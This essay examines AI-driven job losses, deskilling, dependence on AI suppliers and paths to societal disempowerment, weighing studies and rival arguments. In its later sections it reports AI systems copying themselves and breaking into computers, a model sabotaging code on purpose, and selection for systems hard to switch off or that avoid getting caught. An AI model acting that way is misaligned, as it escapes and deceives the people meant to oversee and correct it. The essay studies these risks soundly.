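After the layoffs, Block rehired a few people, at least four according to Miller's *Rehiring Amid Workforce Reductions* (2026), including a design engineer it had laid off by mistake. In August Dorsey said that the company was developing and releasing products faster than before (Adams, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, 2026). In the third quarter, gross profit was $3.2 billion, 22% higher than a year earlier, while spending on product development was $636 million, 11% lower. A Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), interprets this as a sign that AI and automation are making up for the lost staff.

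The profit figures are weak evidence for that. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the rise in adjusted operating income, which nearly doubled to $923 million, almost entirely to Cash App's lending business. A lender can make more loans without needing more programmers, and some of those loans may go bad later. If Block really had overhired, it could have managed without many of these people even without AI. Dorsey's claim about faster releases is more relevant, but Block has begun selling its internal AI tools to other companies, which gives him a commercial reason to credit them. Figures from before and after the cut on outages, errors and the remaining staff's workload would be better evidence.

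Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Releases evidently also depend on people to decide what to build, review the code and test the product, and those tasks keep people employed. But the download figures are a bad sign for programmers' jobs, because if customers don't want much more software, a company whose programmers each produce more will eventually need fewer of them.

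### Whether firms automate because rivals do

Layoff counts show that companies cite AI, but they don't show that competition forces companies to replace staff. Dorsey came close to making that claim about Block when he predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year and said he would rather act "on our own terms" than have to react later. The economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that once a few companies start, "competitive forces may induce others to follow suit". Both described pressure they expected, and Dorsey did not name a rival that had already forced Block to act.

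Surveys give some support for a weaker claim, that competition makes companies buy AI. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% agreed that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand their value. IBM sells AI services, and the question was about investing in technology, not dismissing staff. Angelo also reports a survey of 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, which found that AI had not yet had a major effect on their operations. Fear of rivals may therefore be making companies adopt AI sooner without yet having much effect on their staffing.

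Stated motives are poor evidence in any case, since an executive who wants to cut costs can always blame competition. It would be more convincing if firms cut staff soon after a close rival automated, while similar firms without such a rival did not. (In the basic layoff-trap model, a firm automates the same amount whatever its rivals do, so evidence of imitation would support the everyday idea of a race more than that model.)

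### What would support a forecast of mass unemployment

Stable employment in 2026 cannot refute a forecast about AI that does nearly every job. In the wage example based on Korinek and Suh's model, pay was higher with 70% of tasks automated than with none, and collapsed only when automation went further. But the employment data would have to change in several ways before they supported the forecast.

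Employers are currently hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI and mostly keeping the staff they have. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, employment in those occupations would also fall among workers in their thirties and forties, and layoffs there would rise faster than elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a monthly dashboard, based on ADP's payroll records, that tracks employment by age and exposure and could show such a decline fairly quickly.

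Mass unemployment would occur only if people who lost jobs exposed to AI also struggled to find other work. So far, growth in less exposed occupations has offset most of the decline in exposed jobs among 22- to 25-year-olds. That growth would have to stop, or AI would have to take the new jobs too. The share of all adults with a job would show such a change better than the unemployment rate, and falling pay in the remaining jobs would be another warning sign.

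If AI were causing employment and the labour share to fall, companies would still produce as much as before or more, and job losses would be largest at firms that had automated or at their direct competitors. In an ordinary recession, by contrast, companies need fewer people because they produce less.

Job losses would also have to be far larger to raise unemployment from 4% to 10%. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so that rise would mean about 10 million more people out of work. The layoffs attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 equal about 1.4% of that number. The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs would account for about 15%, but only if AI caused the entire shortfall and none of the people who would have held those jobs found other work.

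## How firms and workers come to depend on AI systems

A company's dependence on AI can build up in five steps, even if it lays nobody off:

1. Employees hand a task to AI because that is quicker or cheaper.
2. They practise the task less and get worse at it, which researchers call deskilling.
3. The company trains fewer juniors, since AI now does the simple work that juniors used to learn from.
4. Checking the AI gets harder, because it produces more work and fewer people could have done that work themselves.
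5. Going back costs more each year, until it is no longer a practical choice.

Competition can force a company to adopt AI, and it also affects whether the company pays for a way to keep operating if the AI fails.

### A yearly saving and a hidden cost

The insurer can handle a claim for $100 with human staff or $60 with AI. With 100,000 claims a year, AI saves it $4 million annually, and 60 of its 100 claims handlers leave. To return to human staff, it would have to refill those 60 jobs. Suppose it costs $10,000 to recruit a former handler who still knows the work and $110,000 to recruit and train a beginner. Each year, 12 of the 60 former handlers retire, forget the work or settle into other jobs.

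| Years since the switch | Saving that year | Former handlers still available | One-off cost of going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | $4 million | 48 | $1.8 million |
| **3** | $4 million | 24 | $4.2 million |
| **5** | $4 million | 0 | $6.6 million |

The accounts show the same saving every year but omit the $1.2 million increase in the cost of going back. By the fifth year, the 40 remaining handlers, who would have to train the beginners, may also be out of practice.

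The switch still pays, since the insurer has saved $20 million by then. The harder decision is whether to keep a fallback by having people continue to handle a tenth of the claims without AI. This would cost $400,000 a year, or $4 for each claim the insurer handles. If there is a 5% chance each year that the AI fails badly enough to force a return to human handling, and the fallback would then save $10 million in retraining and lost business, it is worth $500,000 a year on average, more than it costs. But if rivals without a fallback have pushed the price down to $62 a claim, an insurer that keeps one spends $64 a claim and loses money in 19 years out of 20.

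Far-sighted rivals would not charge $62, because the risk of the AI failing adds $5 a claim to their real costs. Rivals may still charge that price if their managers expect to have moved on by the time the AI fails, or if bankruptcy would spare the owners much of the loss. A failure also costs each insurer less if they all use the same AI, because customers would have nowhere better to go.

*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a manager who decides how heavily a worker uses AI. Even a manager who foresees that the worker will lose skill may rationally accept this in exchange for more output now. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it runs short of seniors, and the loss reaches only 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. Its capacity to do work that AI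 can't do falls much sooner and much further. These dates depend on an assumed pace of adoption and on the assumption that juniors become experts only through unaided work with real consequences. If juniors can also learn from AI, the shortage will be smaller.

Firms also have reason to underinvest in workers' skills because employees can take those skills to another employer. But competition for staff can also encourage firms to build skills. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model firms that cannot outbid each other on pay. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, firms keep them less involved in the work than a firm without competitors would. If workers care a lot, a firm can attract them by letting them practise.

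### Evidence on lost skills

The most direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

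Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for caution. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or report how long the doctors spent looking. The patients also differed between the two periods, though the larger share of men in the second should have raised the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, notes that other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the decline and that the journal has published a correction.

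A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Once adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before.

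The two results may be compatible because their margins of error overlap. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is a 7% fall, with a margin from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A decline of between 11% and 24% would fit both, although the studies counted different kinds of growth. Both studies included too few doctors to settle the question.

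Programmers can also fail to learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored about 4 points lower. It was also not significantly faster at the tasks, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

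How people used the assistant seemed to affect how much they learned. Four participants who had it write all their code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. Participants also took the test immediately after a single session, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last, or whether experienced programmers forget what they already know.

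Other experiments have found similar effects. Singh and colleagues describe one in which school students solved more problems with an unrestricted AI tutor, but after the researchers took it away, they did worse than classmates who had never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which people who had used AI gave up more easily and did worse on their own. Surveys are weaker evidence. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) discusses one that links heavy use to dependence and dependence to lost skills, but that survey measured only whether people thought their skills had declined.

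Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. The study did not measure the pilots' skills before they used automation, so it cannot show how much they had lost. But if office work is similar, people will keep the routine parts of a skill and lose the judgement they need to notice an AI's mistakes.

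### Checking more work with the same people

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told its developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Average code changes per active developer rose from 21 a month to 44. The company produced 3.1 times as many changes in total but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

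The company coped by having AI tools review more of its changes. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%. For every 100 changes the company used to make, it now makes 310, and the number with no human review has risen from about 11 to about 99.

Quality did not visibly suffer, as developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. This suggests that some of the old reviews had been unnecessary. But reversals mostly reflect problems that people notice soon, and He and colleagues warn that they miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may change more slowly.

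Hiring more reviewers would not be enough if they stopped checking carefully. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, reports an argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school that employers have to pay more for careful review as AI improves. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at $1, and the employer sees only whether the final result is right. If the AI errs once in 100 cases, checking changes the result in only one of them, so it is worth the reviewer's effort only if the bonus for a correct result is at least $100. The employer has to pay that bonus in almost every case, since even a reviewer who approves everything is right 99 times out of 100. If the AI errs once in 1,000 cases, the bonus has to be at least $1,000.

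No employer would pay staff this much to check an AI's work. It might instead choose a less reliable AI that keeps staff alert, or stop checking and accept an occasional failure. Employers can lower the cost by rewarding staff for checking rather than for the result. In the experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants with better-designed bonuses relied less blindly on AI, but they also found the work more demanding and completed fewer tasks.

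Bauer reaches a similar conclusion about skill. In Bauer's model, people learn only from cases in which the AI fails, and they forget when they are not involved. To keep their skill, they must work through a share of cases equal to

*γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*),

where *π* is how often the AI fails, *φ* is how fast people learn from failures and *γ* is how fast they forget. With Bauer's numbers, programmers must work through 75% of cases when AI fails in 30% of them, and radiologists 92% when it fails in 10%. These shares are probably too high, because a radiologist who studies a scan before seeing the AI's answer gets some practice even when the AI is right.

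### AI developers as their own customers

AI developers rely on their own products more than most adopters do. Singh and colleagues report that AI generates about three quarters of Google's new code, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approve this code. At Anthropic, Claude writes more than 90% of the code and leads about a quarter of the research work.

These developers might still be able to stop using AI, since their engineers could presumably go back to writing code by hand, as they did a few years ago. But the engineers would be working on programs that AI had largely written, and a rival that kept using AI would pull ahead. Anthropic's researchers can keep using older models during its 14-day waiting period, so the period does not test whether the company could manage without AI.

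Dependence matters more at an AI developer than at an insurer because it affects safety. If a developer suspected that its model was writing flawed code on purpose, it would need people who could find the flaws without that model's help. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the gap in scores between people with and without AI was widest on questions about finding errors. Developers still employ many engineers who learned to program before AI could do it. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from such people and may not outlast them.

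### Relying on a few suppliers

Most companies that use AI rent it from another company, which can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of the use of language models that businesses build into their own software.

Rivalry between AI developers can interrupt a company's access to a model even when the model works properly. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of coding software, had to its Claude models. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf had to find capacity elsewhere and stopped offering Claude to its free users.

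In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users complained that they had lost a model they relied on or felt attached to, and OpenAI restored it to paying customers within days. When it withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which suggests that most people had managed to switch.

Using two AI suppliers does not always protect a firm from outages. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the world's web traffic, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude.

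ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for most of April 2023 because of a dispute with the data protection authority, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure what happens when people suddenly lose access. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. In a later version with more data, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither version suggests lasting dependence, but ChatGPT was only four months old at the time.

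Switching between AI tools can be fairly easy. The company that He and colleagues studied replaced Cursor with Claude Code, another coding tool, over several months while its output kept rising. But its spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 a month in April 2026, a rate of more than $10,000 a year, so a large price increase would now hurt it. For the moment, competition between AI companies protects customers from such an increase.

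### Skills that are not worth keeping

People have given up many skills without regret. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Few people now think literacy was a mistake, though Plato worried that writing would weaken people's memories.

Losing a skill does little harm if the machine is nearly always available and people can tell when it is wrong without having the skill themselves. Calculators meet both conditions because they are cheap, many companies make them, and they almost never get a sum wrong. It also matters whether people learn the basics first. *Brainrot* (2026) points out that calculators do little harm to adults who already know arithmetic. Language models make mistakes that are harder to spot, and a student may use one before learning the subject.

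Colonoscopy is a borderline case. One reaction collected by the Science Media Centre after the Polish study was that the lost skill may not matter if AI finds more cancers. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of 8 percentage points. If doctors' detection rate without AI really falls by 6 points, patients are better off overall if AI is used in more than about 43% of procedures. But the gain varies. A three-month trial of another AI tool at Zhou's own hospital found no improvement, so there would be no benefit there to offset any loss of skill.

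### Ways to keep a fallback

The simplest measure is regular practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allow. An office could set aside days without AI, which would also reveal any tasks that nobody can still do without it. Singh and colleagues list other measures, such as requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases before getting access to AI, or to commit to a judgement before seeing its answer. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI.

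Staffing rules can protect the supply of future experts. Catrinescu recommends giving juniors work that AI can't do and making them answerable for it. Companies can keep reviewers alert by planting errors for them to find, just as airports insert fake images of weapons among real X-rays of luggage. If one case in 20 contains a planted error, reviewers will have errors to find even if the AI rarely makes any.

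A company can reduce supplier risk by making it easier to move its work to another model. It can keep its instructions and test cases in a form that any model can use, and regularly run part of its work on a second model. It can also store a copy of a model with freely downloadable weights, which no supplier can withdraw. These precautions are cheaper than keeping trained staff, but they don't preserve workers' skills.

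All of these measures cost money, which makes them difficult for a company under price pressure. Customers might pay for a fallback if they could tell which companies had one. Bauer suggests that companies could show they have one by accepting more liability for mistakes, since a promise to pay for errors costs a company less if its staff can catch them. This works only where contract law allows such promises and customers can prove fault.

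A rule that applies to every firm keeps those that comply from being undercut. If every insurer in the example had to handle a tenth of its claims without AI, all of them would have costs of $64, and the price would have to rise to cover them. The European Union already has a rule of this kind for suppliers, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Since January 2025, it has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function. But a bank can meet that requirement by arranging to move to another AI supplier, even if none of its staff could do the work.

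## How a whole society could become dependent on AI

A bank whose staff can no longer do the work can hire people who can, as long as such people exist somewhere, but a whole society has nobody else to hire. There are arguments for three ways a society could become this dependent on AI, though each argument has a weak step. People might hand over work until nobody understands the systems they rely on, governments and companies might stop needing people, or competition might favour AI systems that are hard to switch off.

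### Enfeeblement

The enfeeblement that Hendrycks and colleagues fear would happen in steps. People would hand over work to AI for convenience, then stop learning skills they no longer use, and eventually nobody would understand the essential systems well enough to take back control of them.

People may stop learning a skill before AI can do it well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people and firms have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. For example, a student who expects AI to read all medical scans within ten years may decide not to train as a radiologist. If many students do the same and the AI turns out worse than expected, hospitals will still need it, because there will be too few radiologists.

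The last step in the argument, in which nobody understands the systems any more, is the weakest. Most people already don't know how to run a power station or make an antibiotic, and this does little harm because a few specialists do. A society would be helpless only if it lost the specialists too, and it could keep them quite cheaply. If the United States paid 250,000 people, roughly one adult in a thousand, $100,000 a year to keep essential skills in practice, it would spend $25 billion a year, less than a thousandth of national income. Some people also learn things for their own sake, as chess players still do decades after computers began beating the best of them.

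But these specialists could take over only systems that people can still understand. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI may help build companies and infrastructure so complicated that only AI can operate them. Engineers who know today's electricity grid would be of little use if AI had rebuilt it to require thousands of decisions a second. So even a well-educated society could become dependent if it let AI design systems that no person could run.

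### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned with bargaining power than with skill. By gradual disempowerment they mean a slow loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because they cannot function without human work.
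2. AI takes over that work.
3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and voting and other deliberate controls also lose some of their force.
4. Losing influence over one institution makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
5. People end up unable to change course, and possibly unable to secure basic necessities.

Governments need taxpayers, which gives them a reason to keep people productive. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 60 of them from workers. If good schools cost 4 units a year and raise workers' tax payments by a tenth, they bring in 6 units and pay for themselves. If AI companies paid most of the tax and workers paid only 5 units, the same schools would bring in 0.5, and a government that cared only about revenue would close them.

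Governments also need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order or stand aside while a government falls. Automated forces might never refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grow. Laws that AI drafts and interprets may become too complex for people to use without its help.

Markets serve people who have money, and most people get theirs by working. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and pay for work is about 60%. If wages dwindled, companies would earn more by selling to the owners of AI or to other automated companies than to workers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people live well but no longer decide what the economy is for, and a severe one, in which AI businesses outbid people for land and energy and necessities become unaffordable even though the economy looks rich.

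Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Ideas can now also spread partly through AI systems, which write and recommend material that later models learn from. One example is Sydney, a volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that users made famous in 2023. Accounts of it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The harm was small, and developers now usually train their models not to behave this way.

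These losses can reinforce one another. A company that profits from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising that favour more of it, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing laws and attitudes. Some remedies also create a new dependence. If the government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they rely for their money on a government that needs them less than ever.

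It is doubtful that governments would stop serving people just because they no longer needed them. Retired people do little paid work and rarely serve as soldiers, yet many democracies support them generously, partly because they vote. The comparison may not hold, though, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and no country has yet tried to manage without workers. The closest evidence comes from countries that depend on oil revenue.

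### What happened in oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future AI economy to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes from its people. Better schools do not bring an oil state more oil money, so its rulers gain little by building them. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that rely on AI income to lose interest in people in the same way. They think AI's effect would be stronger than oil's, because AI does not run out and could replace even the soldiers and officials that an oil state still needs.

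The political scientist Michael Ross provided well-known evidence for the political half of this claim in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Across 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, those that depended more on oil exports tended to be more authoritarian, even after he controlled for other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A badly governed country may rely on oil because few other businesses can survive there, so bad government may cause the reliance on oil rather than the reverse. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and many of the tests suggested the opposite.

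Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took over profits that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the danger depends on whether the government receives the money, and averaging over a century or more could hide the effect.

Strong institutions seem to protect a country. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those already fairly democratic did not. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries. The economist Steinar Holden, who has advised its finance ministry, points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, an honest and capable bureaucracy and an active press when it found oil. He doubts that countries without these could easily copy Norway.

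Even dictatorships differ widely in how much they do for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers who fear a revolt buy support with public services. Drago and Laine answer that surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

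*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the tokens that AI models process, lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, but Oman's record contradicts this. The paper's main recommendation, to pass such a tax while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens, is sounder.

AI income also differs from oil income. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center lists the economist Hazem Beblawi's three conditions for a rent: the money comes from outside the country, takes little work to produce and goes mostly to the government. American AI companies have many customers at home, spend enormous sums on data centres and keep most of what they earn. OpenAI's annual revenue of about $50 billion is roughly 1% of what the federal government collects.

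If AI companies came to dominate the economy, governments could come to rely on them for revenue instead of on workers. Drago and Laine suggest watching for this shift in where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. But many countries have no leading AI developer and could lose their workers' taxes without gaining much AI income to replace them. Their governments might still want to help people but be unable to pay for it.

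The evidence from oil therefore supports only a narrower version of the intelligence curse, in which income that does not depend on people is dangerous mainly where institutions are already weak. This is somewhat reassuring for established democracies, but AI might let their governments replace the army or the civil service, which oil never did.

### Votes, helpful AI and rival suppliers

People would keep their votes even if they lost their jobs. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people could use those votes to regulate AI and share out the gains, especially with workers it had displaced. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democracies to restrain AI, because they already fail to restrain private economic power. This goes too far, since democracies have broken up monopolies and taxed companies to pay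 for pensions and health care. But they did so while they needed workers, so we can't tell from this record what they would do if they no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to advise them and to write and implement laws. Voters could then replace the politicians without changing much of what the government did. Votes would still matter a great deal, but only if someone could find out what the government's AI was doing and order it to do something else.

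AI that faithfully served its user might help with that by explaining a bill to a voter, finding a clause that benefits one company or assisting residents with a campaign. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would then be using AI to check AI. This is a serious weakness if both systems come from the same supplier and share its faults, but a much smaller one if the voter's system is independent. Governments and large companies could also afford far more AI than a residents' group, so helpful AI would strengthen everyone but might not make them more equal.

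Competition between suppliers also gives people some protection. If several companies sell similar models, none can easily dictate terms to a government, and customers can leave a company that abuses its position. However, this does not restore workers' bargaining power, because having more AI suppliers to choose from does not make an employer need its staff more.

The most general objection is that people will notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks they depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and would expect conflict to change its course. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and unrest, but they expect AI to weaken all of these and companies to use their growing wealth to overcome political resistance.

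The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. More than 1,100 employees of AI developers publicly asked for a way to slow AI down, and the White House accord followed within months, but it did not limit how fast AI could be developed. Jedlička's objection gives reason to think a smooth loss of human power is less likely, but the future could still be unsafe, because he thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause severe social conflict.

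### Selection for systems that are hard to switch off

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar worry through evolution. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, which need not involve living things:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

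AI systems meet all three conditions because companies make many different models, build new ones from the designs and data of old ones, and copy whatever sells. Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish systems, meaning those whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, intentionally or not. A system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it may earn its owner more money.

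A system that is hard to remove also stays in use longer. Suppose firms use 100 AI systems that are easy to remove and 100 that are deeply embedded in daily operations. Each year they remove 30% of the easy ones but only 10% of the embedded ones, because removing those disrupts the business. How the mix changes over time also depends on which kind they buy as replacements.

| Replacements that firms buy | Embedded share after five years | Embedded share in the long run |
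|---|---|---|
| **Half of each kind** | 67% | 75% |
| **Only embedded systems** | 92% | 100% |
| **Only easily removed systems** | 30% | 0% |

Embedded systems take over most of the market in the first row, even though nobody prefers them. In the last row, buyers who insist on systems that are easy to remove reverse this trend.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich base their reply on that power to choose. Lewontin's conditions also cover dog breeding, which has produced many gentle, obedient animals because breeders choose which dogs reproduce. Developers likewise choose which AI models to train, copy and release. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. They concede that breeding does not guarantee safety, since some breeders want fighting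 dogs. They also agree that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human control could be very dangerous.

Their reply works well against the claim that competition will produce AI that seeks power, because few customers want that, but less well against the claim that it will produce dependence. A developer gains when customers find its product hard to give up, so it may deliberately choose the trait that worries Hendrycks. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of social media, where companies keep the formats that hold people's attention and drop the rest, which doesn't require any program to have a will to survive.

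OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for about six months longer because users were attached to it, but still withdrew it.

Biologists have since joined the dispute. In a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control the AI's reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens without them (summarised in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry accepts the distinction but thinks such an ecosystem is further away than they suggest.

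*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that even breeding can go wrong, because developers increasingly have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or broke into other computers to do so.

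Those experiments show that AI could escape its breeders' control, but not that it has begun to evolve. Evolution would take many generations of copies that differed and competed, and Müller and colleagues agree that the copying seen so far did not result from evolution. They want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that regulators cannot enforce this without a measurable test of when a system has become able to evolve.

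Central control is also hard to combine with competition between suppliers. In the optimistic story that Hendrycks tells but dismisses as improbable, one trustworthy company dominates the market and can therefore decide what AI is like. Competition protects better against a company that abuses its power, but a careful developer cannot stop its rivals from selling systems that are harder to remove. A rule requiring every supplier to offer a tested way to remove its product would preserve competition and stop suppliers from gaining an advantage by making their systems hard to remove.

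### Keeping a way back

Dependence on AI need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost their influence and permanently lost every realistic means of restoring it. A country could therefore rely on AI for almost everything and still be able to reverse that dependence, if it kept the authority, people and equipment to do so.

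*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends laws that make a government's emergency AI systems shut down automatically after a fixed period, and independent boards that can withdraw permission to use AI. These safeguards are of little use without people who can do the work without AI. If an AI system pays everyone's pension and no official knows how to do it, parliament will renew the system's permission every time. A government could test whether its staff could cope by running one district's pensions without AI for a month. It could also refuse to buy any essential system that its own engineers could not operate in a simplified form.

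People also need an income that the government cannot easily use against them. A yearly payment gives officials more leverage than shares that people own outright, although a government strong enough to ignore its voters could seize the shares too. The study of oil discoveries suggests setting up such protections early, because the countries that escaped harm were already fairly democratic when the oil money arrived.

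Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could give some warning, including AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. None of these would show whether a country could still reverse course. To find that out, the country would have to practise running its power grid, payments and hospitals without AI, and record how long each took to recover.
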